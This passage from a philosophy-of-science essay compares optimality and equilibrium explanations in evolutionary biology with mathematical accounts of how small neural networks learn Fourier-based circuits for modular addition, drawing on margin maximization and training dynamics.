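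These explanations may be causal more often than Batterman, Rice and Povich suggest. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, argues that the usual reasons for calling them noncausal fail. An explanation can leave out causal details and still be causal, and the mathematics it uses can represent causes. On an interventionist account like Woodward's, there is good evidence that even the number of dimensions is a cause. Nobody can change how many dimensions space has, but the explanation depends on the sample's dimension, and an experimenter can change that by making a magnet as a film so thin that it behaves as a two-dimensional system. β should then be close to 1/8 instead of 0.33.

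### Many starting points or many systems

Povich says in a note that Sober's equilibrium explanations raise no new difficulties, since they also show that many causal details are irrelevant. But Sober and Batterman show different kinds of details to be irrelevant. Sober considers one population and shows that it would have reached the same sex ratio from a different starting point. He holds fixed the members of the population, the resources needed to raise a son and the way the animals mate. Batterman considers systems that differ in what they consist of and how their parts interact, and shows that they behave alike anyway.

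The term "basin of attraction" appears in both arguments, which can hide this difference. In Sober's argument, one system moves through a basin over time. In renormalization, a basin is a set of models, and moving through it means describing a system in less and less detail.

Either kind of independence can exist without the other. In Hamilton's model, if selection takes each population to its equilibrium from any mixed starting ratio, we can ignore where the population started, but the equilibrium ratio still depends on how many females share a host.

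When a uniaxial magnet cools below its critical temperature, its magnetization can point either way along its axis, and the direction may depend on a magnetic field that someone applied earlier. If it does, we need that part of the magnet's history to explain the direction. But the strength of the magnetization near the critical temperature follows the same law in every magnet of the same universality class, whichever way it points. A proof that many systems behave alike, whether they are magnets or trained networks, therefore doesn't show that any one of them would have reached the same state from a different starting point.

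Fisher's argument for the even sex ratio holds for any starting ratio that includes both sexes, and for species that live in pairs or in harems. These two kinds of independence may be why Sober and Batterman can each use it as an example.

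## Deriving a network's circuit from what training rewards

Without tracing how dung flies evolved, Parker calculated how long one should copulate. The most complete calculation of this kind for a neural network concerns one that adds modulo a prime number *p*, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. For instance, 50 + 40 modulo 71 is 19. The network learns from pairs of numbers and their answers.

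### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually gave the right answer for almost all the others.

The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock. It places each number *a* on a circle, at an angle of 2π*ka*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*, or how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, and a full turn drops out by itself. With *p* = 71 and *k* = 1, the number 50 is 50/71 of the way around. Another 40/71 of a turn leads past the starting point to 19/71, which is the position of 19. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score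 based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

which is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. In this example, 18 and 20 both get 0.996, almost as much as 19. At another frequency, different wrong answers lie next to the right one, so adding the cosines for several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. Nanda and colleagues' network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It could have used any of 56, since *k* and *p* − *k* give the same cosines. When they removed the five from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whereas removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

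These experiments show how the network adds, but not why it adds this way rather than, say, by storing a table of answers. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) answer this for a simpler network in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showing that a circuit of this kind is the best one for that network.

### From the loss to the margin

Morwani and colleagues' network has one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron has a weight *u*(*a*) for every possible first number, a weight *v*(*b*) for every second number, and a weight *w*(*c*) for every answer. To the score of answer *c*, it contributes

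(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² × *w*(*c*).

A neuron's *activation* is the function it applies to its total. Here that function is squaring, which makes the mathematics manageable. Most networks use other activations, such as *ReLU*, which turns negative totals into zero.

The loss combines *cross-entropy*, a standard measure of error that falls as the right answer's score rises above the rest, with a regularization term multiplied by a small number λ. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a network that already gets every answer right can still reduce it by making all its weights larger. Doubling the weights multiplies every score by eight, because each contribution to a score is a product of three weights. Regularization limits this growth by penalizing large weights.

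When λ is very small, the weights that minimize the loss are large, and so are the margins, the gaps between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. A pair's cross-entropy shrinks roughly exponentially with its margin. If only one wrong answer is close, a margin of 10 leaves an error of about 0.00005, and a margin of 20 leaves about 0.000000002. Nearly all the remaining error therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, so the lowest loss comes from making the smallest margin as large as possible for a given total size of weights. Morwani and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and others that makes this exact. If we rescale the weights of the lowest-loss network to a standard size, its smallest margin approaches the largest possible at that size as λ approaches zero.

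To measure the size of the weights, Morwani and colleagues define a neuron's size as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They limit the sum of the cubes of these sizes to 1, because a neuron's contribution also grows with the cube of its size. A neuron twice as large contributes eight times as much and uses up eight times as much of the limit, so the limit doesn't favor a few large neurons over many small ones.

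### One frequency per neuron

The smallest margin is hard to maximize directly, because it depends on the worst pair and the worst wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues start with an average instead. For each pair, they subtract the average score of the wrong answers from the score of the right answer, and then they average the results over all pairs. This average can't be lower than the smallest margin, so its maximum is an upper limit on the smallest margin. The average is also a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so we can look for the best single neuron.

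Squaring *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) gives *u*(*a*)² + 2*u*(*a*)*v*(*b*) + *v*(*b*)². The terms *u*(*a*)² and *v*(*b*)² each depend on only one of the two numbers, so on average they raise right and wrong answers equally and cancel out. Only the product 2*u*(*a*)*v*(*b*) helps to pick out the right answer.

The next step uses Fourier analysis. Any list of *p* numbers is a sum of a constant and waves that repeat a whole number of times over the list. For *p* = 71 there are 35 such frequencies. A *Fourier coefficient* records how large the wave at one frequency is and where it starts, its *phase*. Let *U*ⱼ, *V*ⱼ and *W*ⱼ be the sizes of the coefficients of *u*, *v* and *w* at frequency *j*. Over all pairs, products of waves with different frequencies average to zero. If the phases are right, the neuron's average margin is therefore

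4/((*p* − 1)*p*²) × Σ *U*ⱼ*V*ⱼ*W*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over frequencies from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2. The phases are right when the phase of *w* is the sum of the phases of *u* and *v*. Changing a phase uses none of the budget, so the best neuron always meets this condition.

The budget for a neuron of size 1 limits the squares:

Σ (*U*ⱼ² + *V*ⱼ² + *W*ⱼ²) ≤ *p*/2.

At any one frequency, the product is largest when the three coefficients are equal. The score is highest when one frequency gets the whole budget. Halving a frequency's budget divides each coefficient by √2 and their product by about 2.8, so two frequencies with half the budget each score 2/2.8, or about 0.71, of what one frequency would score with all of it. Five equal shares score 0.45, and a split of 90 percent to 10 percent scores 0.89.

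So the best neuron uses its whole budget on one frequency, and its three lists of weights are cosine waves at that frequency. Using a single frequency is best because the product has three coefficients. If it had only two, halving the budget would halve the product, so splitting the budget between frequencies would not reduce the total.

### Why the network needs every frequency

A neuron scores equally well at any frequency. A network could therefore put all its neurons at frequency 1 and still have the highest possible average margin, but its smallest margin would be tiny. With *p* = 71, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.996 for its neighbors. That gap is 0.004, while the average gap over all wrong answers is just above 1, so the smallest margin is about 0.4 percent of the average.

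If the network uses all 35 frequencies equally, the cosines add up to 35 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong answer. Every wrong answer is then 35.5 behind, so the smallest margin equals the average and the network reaches the upper limit.

Any other network that reaches the limit must also give all the wrong answers the same score. A pattern of scores with one peak that is flat everywhere else contains every frequency in equal strength. Each neuron supplies only one frequency, so if no neuron supplied a particular frequency, some wrong answers would score higher than others.

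However, leaving out one frequency lowers the smallest margin by only about 3 percent if the other 34 share the budget equally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the number of frequencies needed to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. As with Parker's curve, solutions close to the optimum can be almost as good.

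The network needs several neurons for each frequency because one neuron also produces unwanted waves. Squaring a sum of two cosines gives a wave that depends on *a* + *b*, but also waves that depend on *a* − *b*, 2*a* and 2*b*. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, calculate that only two fifths of the variation in the optimal network's neurons depends on *a* + *b* alone. Other neurons can cancel the rest, since

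(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*.

Two neurons can therefore produce a clean product. The cosine of *a* + *b* − *c* expands into four such products, so eight neurons per frequency are enough.

Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers networks with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons and a dataset of all *p*² pairs. The largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√*p* × (*p* − 1)).

In every network that achieves the maximum margin, each neuron has a single frequency and the right phases, and at least one neuron has each frequency. For *p* = 71, the theorem requires at least 280 neurons, the optimal network uses all 35 frequencies, and the margin is about 0.00046. The margin is this small only because the budget keeps the weights small.

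### What the trained networks contained

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons to add modulo 71, using 40,000 steps of gradient descent. Before training, each neuron's *power*, the squared size of its waves, was spread over many frequencies. After training with the squaring activation and the cube-based regularization, almost all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. Every frequency was represented by roughly the same number of neurons, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum.

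They also trained a more standard network, with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Each neuron had about 90 percent of its power at one frequency, and the neurons were again spread almost evenly over the frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover this network, so the result suggests the conclusion holds approximately outside the theorem's conditions.

This match is more detailed than the one between Parker's predicted 41 minutes and the observed 36, because the theorem specifies the shape of each neuron's weights, how their phases are related and which frequencies appear. The measured margin is also direct evidence that training came close to the optimum in these runs. Parker had no comparable measurement of how close the flies were to the maximum fertilization rate.

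### A table of answers

A network can add correctly without using cosines, so the derivation helps explain why a network would use them. Morwani and colleagues show this by constructing a network that stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers. It uses two neurons per pair, which cancel each other unless both inputs match that pair. This network gets every answer right, but its weights are spread evenly over all the frequencies.

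For *p* = 71, the best scaling of these weights gives a margin of about 0.00008, a sixth of the maximum. This is roughly what the rule for splitting the budget predicts, since 35 equal shares give 1/√35, or 0.17, of the maximum. The optimal network therefore uses one frequency per neuron rather than a table of answers because doing so gives six times the margin for the same budget.

The experiments don't show that training avoided the table for this reason. The table needs 10,082 neurons and the trained networks had 500, so they couldn't have contained it, whatever its margin. A better test would use a network large enough for both solutions, or a table that needs fewer neurons.

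### More inputs and other tasks

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of *k* numbers. Its neurons raise the total to the power *k* instead of squaring it, and the budget changes to match. The average margin then depends on products of *k* + 1 coefficients, so splitting the budget lowers the margin more. With four inputs, a neuron that divides its budget between two frequencies reaches 0.35 of the maximum margin, compared with 0.71 for two inputs.

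The number of neurons in their construction also grows quickly, to

2^(2*k* − 2) × (*p* − 1).

For four numbers modulo 47, this is 2,944 neurons. Li and colleagues trained a network of that size on half of the nearly five million possible inputs. Individual neurons ended up with almost all their power at a single frequency, and together they covered all 23 frequencies about evenly. The researchers found the same pattern with three and five numbers. A result like the theorem's can therefore hold even when the network is trained on only half the data.

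In one-layer transformers trained on the same kind of task, Li and colleagues also found wave patterns in the *attention* weights, which determine how the network combines its inputs. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so these patterns resemble what it predicts but don't confirm it.

Morwani and colleagues apply their method to two other tasks. The first is deciding whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The optimal neurons ignore all the other bits and weight the relevant ones equally. The second is combining two permutations into one. In this task, *irreducible representations*, which are basic ways of writing the permutations as matrices, take the place of frequencies, and each optimal neuron uses one. For some groups of operations, however, the optimal network uses only some of the representations. Using one per neuron therefore seems to be a more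 general result than using all of them across the network, which depends on the task. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), the original proof covers only groups whose irreducible representations use real numbers. That paper extends the analysis to all finite groups and to longer sequences.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the cube-based regularization is not standard. They trained ReLU networks with ordinary cross-entropy on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each of the 512 neurons still had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. They derive such features from the course of training instead of from the optimum, as do *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026).

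### The derivation as an optimality model

Morwani and colleagues' derivation has the same parts as Parker's model:

| Part | Dung flies | Addition modulo *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy set | All copulation times | All settings of the weights |
| Currency | Eggs fertilized per minute | Smallest margin over all pairs |
| Constraint | 156 minutes of searching and guarding | A fixed budget for the weights |
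| Trade-off | Time with this female or finding the next | Power at one frequency or at another |
| Optimization assumption | Selection brings flies to the best time | Training brings weights to the lowest loss |

The margin is a better-justified currency than those used in biology, where the link to fitness is an assumption. Wei's theorem proves that the margin can replace the loss when regularization is weak.

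As with the flies, Rice's and Woodward's views could each fit part of this explanation. One frequency scores better than two because of how products and squares grow, a mathematical fact that nobody could change. But the network has this trade-off because someone gave it a squaring activation and limited its weights, and changing either may change the circuit.

### What the loss leaves out

Morwani and colleagues write that "margin maximization alone" can specify what the network learns. But the largest margin depends on the kind of network, its activation, the dataset and how the weights are measured, so the loss by itself doesn't determine the circuit.

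The activation can change the best shape for the weights. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks to add modulo 97 and found that most neurons' input weights formed square waves, jumping between a high and a low value, instead of cosines. Their phases still obeyed the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases. Swaroop then built networks by hand with each shape. With 64 neurons, the accuracies were:

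| Input weights | ReLU | Squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine waves | 37% | 96% |
| Square waves | 44% | 80% |

Square waves are more accurate with ReLU and cosines with squaring, as we would expect if the activation helps determine the optimum. But these results measure accuracy rather than margin. He and colleagues also found almost perfect cosines in ReLU networks, so the activation can't be the whole reason for the square waves. The two experiments differed in the modulus and in how many of the pairs the networks trained on, too.

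Another possible reason is the *norm*, the way the size of the weights is measured. Morwani and colleagues include the cube-based norm explicitly in their loss, but the training method can also favor a particular norm. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites evidence that AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, tends toward the largest margin for a given limit on the largest single weight. A network can raise all its other weights to the same size without exceeding that limit, which would favor square waves. Swaroop used AdamW, so this may help explain the result, although He and colleagues used it too and got cosines.

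Architecture also seems to matter. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56 frequencies, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six to eight in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. The theorem doesn't apply to either architecture, so these results don't refute it. But it can't explain why these networks use so few frequencies, and in the network it does cover, the optimum uses them all. The learning rule can matter too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks adding modulo 31 needed 6.7 frequencies to keep 95 percent of their accuracy when trained with a standard method, and 9.3 with an alternative called DFC.

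The dataset matters because a table needs to store only the pairs the network trains on. With fewer pairs, each can have a larger share of the budget, while the margin of the circuit with all 35 frequencies stays the same. For *p* = 71, the table has the larger margin on the training data once there are fewer than about 830 pairs, a sixth of the total. The optimum is then no longer the circuit in the theorem, even though the task and the form of the loss haven't changed. The full dataset also leaves no unseen pairs, so the theorem alone can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network correctly answered pairs it hadn't trained on.

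The theorem also depends on width, and it doesn't describe the best network modulo 71 when there are fewer than 280 neurons. These conditions are part of the explanation, as the 156 minutes are in Parker's model, so anyone explaining a circuit by its optimality has to state them.

The derivation also needs the optimization assumption. Wei's theorem is about *global minimizers*, the networks with the lowest possible loss, but gradient descent can stop elsewhere. Morwani and colleagues write that solutions such as the table have a lower margin "and thus are not reached by training", but this follows only if training finds the best solution. They cite results showing that, once the loss is low enough, the weights of networks like theirs tend toward a point where no small change improves the margin to first order. Such a point need not have the largest margin. The margins they measured were close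 to the optimum, but this doesn't show that training would come close from every initialization. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also point out that the theorem describes the best solution but not when its structure forms during training.

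## The view that training itself must be explained

Morwani and colleagues' theorem describes the best network for adding modulo *p*, but it does not describe any training steps. Some researchers think this leaves out the main thing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of neural networks will be a mechanics of the learning process.

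### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues compare a network in training to an object moving under forces. The network's motion depends on the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rule, which includes the initialization and the step size. Researchers know all of these exactly and can record every weight at every step. But there are far too many weights to follow one by one, so the theory should predict coarse quantities such as the average loss, as the gas laws describe pressure instead of single molecules.

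Proponents of this view argue that other approaches also lead back to training. For example, if networks do well on new data because they have a bias toward simple functions, as statisticians say, we would still need to know how training produces that bias.

Their best evidence comes from networks that learn the same task but end up different inside. In one experiment, which they reproduce from work published in 2019, a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. The larger network's output is multiplied by a constant. When the constant is 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. The constant doesn't change which functions the network can compute. But we need the initialization to explain the weights in the second case, because they are still close to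 it.

The step size also affects which low point the weights reach, though it appears nowhere in the loss. Suppose that near a low point the loss is ½*cw*², where *c* measures how sharply it curves. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies *w* by 1 − η*c*. If *c* is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, so training can't settle there. The limit is 200 at a step size of 0.01 and 100 at 0.02. In typical networks trained on all the data at once, the curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value.

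This is a good argument against explaining a network by its loss alone, but it gives less support to explaining the network by its training history. The limit of 2/η rules out sharply curved regions of the loss surface wherever training starts, so an explanation that uses the limit has to mention the learning rule but not the path that training took.

Simon and colleagues' own examples include explanations of that sort. When a network sorts inputs into classes, its last layer often ends up representing each class as a tight cluster, with the clusters evenly spaced. Theorists have explained this as the arrangement with the lowest loss when regularization is weak. Simon and colleagues also list as an open question whether training minimizes some measure of complexity among functions with low loss. If it does, the explanation would be an optimality model with complexity as its currency. These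 examples are consistent with the name "learning mechanics", since mechanics in physics also includes the study of equilibrium, but they make learning mechanics more similar to Morwani and colleagues' derivation than one would expect from the name.

### Saphra's case against studying only the finished network

Naomi Saphra studies how language models develop during training. In her Gradient article *Interpretability Creationism*, she recalls that Europeans once thought a cuckoo's egg was an honor to the nesting bird, which fed the chick out of hospitality. People could see that the cuckoo was exploiting its host only by considering how the cuckoo's behavior evolved. Saphra thinks that researchers who look only at a finished network risk accepting the same kind of appealing but mistaken explanation.

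In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Some networks that classify images contain neurons that respond strongly to just one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing, performance improved, though one might naturally suppose that the network needs them. Saphra suggests that they may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having developed early in training and remained without being important to the finished network.

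If she is right, this is a hard case for anyone who derives circuits from the loss, because calculating the best network can't explain a feature that network lacks. The experiment doesn't quite show that the best network lacks the feature, since a network can perform better without having a lower training loss. Regularization also works against vestiges, because it keeps shrinking any weight that doesn't help reduce errors. Such a weight can survive if there is no regularization, if training stops too early, or if other parts of the network depend on it.

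In a different kind of example, from Saphra's own research, her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which handled new text differently. They suspected that each cluster was a separate basin. But the same clusters would have appeared if one of them were an earlier stage of training that the slower runs hadn't yet left. The researchers couldn't tell which was true from the finished models, so they examined *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. As training went on, models near the center of either cluster became more closely tied to it, as expected of a basin, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

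This seems to me the most useful part of her argument for anyone who wants to explain by equilibrium.

Whether a state is an equilibrium depends on how the system changes over time, so we may need evidence from the trajectory even if the finished explanation omits the trajectory.

Saphra doesn't claim that every question needs the training history. A finished model can show that a neuron responds to a certain property, and causal claims need experiments. She proposes repeating whatever analysis one is doing on several checkpoints. For instance, in a language model that learned by filling in missing words, one type of internal structure appeared and then the model quickly got better at difficult grammar. The timing is evidence that the two are connected.

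She also adapts the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing evolution with gradient descent. Simon and colleagues repeat the comparison. But Fisher's account of the sex ratio is an evolutionary explanation, and it does not depend on the history of any particular species. Similarly, a circuit could make sense only in the light of gradient descent and still be explained without its training trajectory, if training would have led to it from almost any starting point.

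### A two-layer linear network

In a network simple enough to solve exactly, we can see which facts we need the training trajectory to explain. A *linear network* has no activation function, so each layer only multiplies and adds. As Simon and colleagues describe, Andrew Saxe and others showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting weights, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently of the others. A pattern here is a link between a combination of inputs and a combination of outputs, and its strength *s* measures how pronounced the link is.

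For one pattern, let *u* be the weight in the first layer and *v* the weight in the second. The network's version of the pattern has strength *a* = *uv*, and the loss is ½(*s* − *uv*)². With very small steps, gradient descent gives

d*u*/d*t* = *v*(*s* − *uv*)/*T* and d*v*/d*t* = *u*(*s* − *uv*)/*T*,

where *T* sets the time scale. If *u* and *v* start equal, they stay equal, and then

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/*T*.

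From any positive starting value, *a* rises when it is below *s* and falls when it is above *s*, so it ends at *s*. If *a* is exactly zero, it stays there, like a population in Sober's diagram that has no individuals with trait A. So to explain why *a* equals *s*, we need to know only that it started above zero and that training lasted long enough.

The time *a* takes to reach half of *s* from a small start *a*₀ is

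*t* = (*T*/2*s*) × ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1).

From *a*₀ = 0.001, a pattern with *s* = 4 gets halfway at about 1.04*T*, and one with *s* = 1 at about 3.45*T*. The table compares them with a network that has a single layer, where one weight *w* takes the place of *uv* and d*w*/d*t* = (*s* − *w*)/*T*:

| Training time | Two layers, *s* = 4 | Two layers, *s* = 1 | One layer, either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
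| 1*T* | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2*T* | almost 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 3*T* | almost 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4*T* | almost 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5*T* | almost 100% | 96% | 99% |

The one-layer network learns the two patterns at the same rate, while the two-layer network learns the strong one first. The optimum doesn't explain this difference, because both networks can represent the same patterns and their best weights produce the same outputs. With two layers, the slope for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so the network learns a pattern very slowly while both weights are small. This slow phase ends sooner for a strong pattern.

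If we stop training at 2*T*, the two-layer network has learned the strong pattern and about 5 percent of the weak one. The optimum contains both, so it can't explain why the weak one is nearly absent. This matters when weak patterns are accidents of the training data. Simon and colleagues mention a hypothesis that learning strong patterns first helps networks separate signal from noise.

However, the order doesn't depend on every detail of the start. If both patterns start at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, both take longer, but the strong one still gets halfway first. If the strong one starts at 0.001, the weak one would have to start above 0.11, more than a hundred times higher, to get halfway first. We can therefore explain the order with the equation of motion and the fact that both patterns started small, without describing any particular run. Much of learning mechanics similarly explains trajectories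 by general laws that cover many histories.

### Frequencies in order of strength

*Alternating Gradient Flows* finds similar steps in a network that adds modulo *p*. The network has a squaring activation, like Morwani and colleagues' network, but it is trained on squared error and starts with very small weights. The paper calls a neuron *dormant* while it is too small to affect the output and *active* after that. A dormant neuron's weights change direction much faster than they change size, so before the neuron grows, it turns toward a direction that would reduce the remaining error. When one neuron becomes large enough to be active, the loss drops quickly. The other dormant neurons then respond to the error that is left, and the loss stays nearly level until the next one becomes active.

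Networks for this task usually receive a number *a* as a *one-hot* encoding, a list of *p* entries with a 1 in position *a* and zeros elsewhere. *Alternating Gradient Flows* allows the list to contain any values. The list shifted by *a* places represents *a*, and the network has to produce the list shifted by *a* + *b* places. In an experiment with *p* = 20, the list was a sum of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5.

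According to the paper's formula, the loss at each stage is the sum of the squared strengths still to be learned, divided by *p*, so it falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The growth rate of a dormant neuron depends on the cube of the strength, so starting from the same size, a neuron at frequency 3 grows eight times more slowly than one at frequency 1. The finished network contains all three frequencies, and we couldn't tell from it which one was learned first.

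The paper states that a dormant neuron turns toward the strongest frequency from almost any start. Its formula seems to allow exceptions. Suppose a neuron has a share *q* of its squared weights at the frequency with strength 10 and the rest at the one with strength 5. If its phases are right and its three coefficients at each frequency are equal, its growth rate is proportional to

8*q*^(3/2) + (1 − *q*)^(3/2).

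As *q* rises from zero, this falls until *q* reaches 1/65, then rises. A neuron that starts with less than 1/65 at the stronger frequency will therefore move toward the weaker one. Both frequencies have a basin of attraction, but the stronger one's is much larger.

If the two strengths are equal, the dividing line is at one half, and the starting point alone determines the outcome. This is true of one-hot encoding, because a list with a single 1 contains every frequency equally. So strength can't explain which frequency a neuron has in Morwani and colleagues' networks.

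The theory also has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers only two-layer networks with small starting weights, and their proof that it matches gradient descent applies only to a simpler kind of network. In practice, the loss often doesn't fall in visible steps.

### How a neuron gets its frequency

He and colleagues take up the one-hot case. At the start, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the neuron's input weights, β the size of the wave in its output weights, and *D* the misalignment, or how far the phases are from the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases. While the weights are small, the frequencies don't affect one another, and

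dα/d*t* ≈ 2*p*αβ cos *D*

dβ/d*t* ≈ *p*α² cos *D*.

The misalignment shrinks toward zero during training. A frequency that starts large and well aligned grows fastest and ends up dominating the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since each frequency's chance of dominating depends on its random sizes and phase at initialization. They prove it for frequencies that start at the same size, where the least misaligned one comes to dominate.

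A small lead is enough because growth speeds up as the waves get larger. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, α is √2 times β for both, and one starts 10 percent larger. The larger one is twice the size of the other when it has grown tenfold, and eleven times the size when it has grown a hundredfold. In the two-layer linear network, if one of two equally strong patterns started 10 percent larger, it would stay 10 percent larger for as long as both were small.

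We need a particular neuron's starting weights to explain why it has frequency 4 rather than 9. But we may not need the training steps that followed if those weights already determine the frequency.

He and colleagues also trained networks on three quarters of the pairs, with strong regularization. The network first fitted the training pairs and their mirror images (*b* + *a* for *a* + *b*) but failed on pairs that were new in both orders. Regularization then gradually removed each neuron's weaker frequencies, and accuracy on the new pairs rose. The last stage began at around step 10,000. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. A network stopped in the first stage resembles the linear network stopped at 2*T*, because we have to say how far training had gone to explain what it lacks.

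### Finding the waves in the data

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network contains from the "forward" question of why training produces that circuit. Training need not find waves just because waves can represent modular addition. They also object that He and colleagues' analysis assumes waves are the right patterns to look for, because it begins by splitting the weights into waves.

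Wang and colleagues start from the training data instead. If we fix the first number at *x*, the answer is the second number moved *x* places around the circle. Moving a wave around the circle by any number of places changes its phase but not its shape. So when we write the weights as waves, the main terms in the training equations separate into one set for each frequency, at least while the weights are small.

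The same method works for XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. Here the patterns that keep their shape are lists of +1 and −1, known as Hadamard patterns. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR for the numbers from 0 to 63, and the neurons that grew concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. This result supports the forward derivation but doesn't favor it over the static one. For XOR, the irreducible representations in Morwani and colleagues' analysis are these same lists, so both derivations rely on the symmetry of the operation.

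In a more specific test, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to add modulo 7 and ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 percent of these. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are only three frequencies. The theorem about the optimum doesn't predict which neuron will have which frequency, because the assignment doesn't affect the margin.

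Their theory also explains why, when some of the training answers are random, the loss at first falls faster on those examples than on the correct ones. Two different pairs that share their first number never have the same correct sum, but they sometimes have the same random answer, and examples that share both a number and an answer push the weights in the same direction. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training, however, and this finding too concerns the beginning of training.

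### Whether the two derivations compete

The static derivation does not address order, timing or the frequency of a particular neuron, so the two derivations do not compete on those questions. Both address why each neuron has one frequency rather than several, and they do so in closely related ways. He and colleagues show that when all the scores are near zero, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the average margin. Early in training, gradient descent therefore increases the same average that Morwani and colleagues maximized to find the best neuron. The product of three coefficients that lowers this average when a neuron's budget is split between frequencies also makes the stronger of two frequencies outgrow the weaker.

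The dynamic derivation thus gives a reason to expect training to move toward the optimum, which is part of what the static derivation had to assume. It plays the same role for the circuit as inheritance and selection do for Parker's flies. But its equations hold only early in training, while the weights are small, and the theorem concerns the large weights of the lowest-loss network, at the end of training.

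The static and lottery accounts do compete over why the trained networks contain every frequency. On the static account, it is because a network missing a frequency would have a lower smallest margin, and on the lottery account, it is because there are many neurons and few frequencies. If each of Morwani and colleagues' 500 neurons had drawn one of the 35 frequencies at random, some frequency would be missing in only about one run in 56,000. Finding all 35 is therefore no evidence that the margin played a role.

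The number of neurons at each frequency would be better evidence. Random draws would typically give each frequency about 14 neurons, plus or minus 3 or 4, so much more even counts would suggest that training was correcting the balance. One could also remove a frequency from every neuron before training. He and colleagues prove that a frequency missing from a neuron at the start stays negligible there during the early stage of training. If the frequency appeared later, the static account would explain its presence better than the lottery does. If it never appeared, an ordinary network would have all its frequencies only because its initialization did.

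## Does training reach the predicted optimum from any start?

The margins that Morwani and colleagues measured do not show whether training would come close to the optimum from almost any initialization. Theorists have proved that some simplified networks reach the predicted optimum from almost any initialization, and that others can end up away from it.

### Two weights that add up to 2

The smallest example has two weights and one requirement, *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. Let the loss be

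½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)².

The slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts, and the difference between them stays constant. From (0, 0), both weights rise to 1. From (3, 0), the sum has to fall by 1, so each weight falls by a half, and training ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both end points have zero loss.

Every other point on the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 also has zero loss, and training ends at the one nearest to where it started. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) cites proofs that this holds for linear least-squares problems in general. The loss explains why the weights add up to 2. We also need the starting weights to explain why the first weight is 2.5 rather than 1, but not the steps in between.

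Adding a slight penalty on large weights removes this dependence on the starting weights if training lasts long enough. If we add (λ/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss, the difference between the weights shrinks in proportion to exp(−λ*t*), where *t* is training time. With λ = 0.01, both starts end at about (0.995, 0.995), and a smaller λ moves the end point closer to (1, 1). The sum's distance from its final value falls to 1 percent of its initial size in about 2.3 units of time, but the difference between the weights takes about 460 units to shrink by the same factor. If we stopped at 50, the weights that started at (3, 0) would be at about (1.9, 0.1) and still moving, even though the error had almost stopped changing long before.

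### Neural collapse

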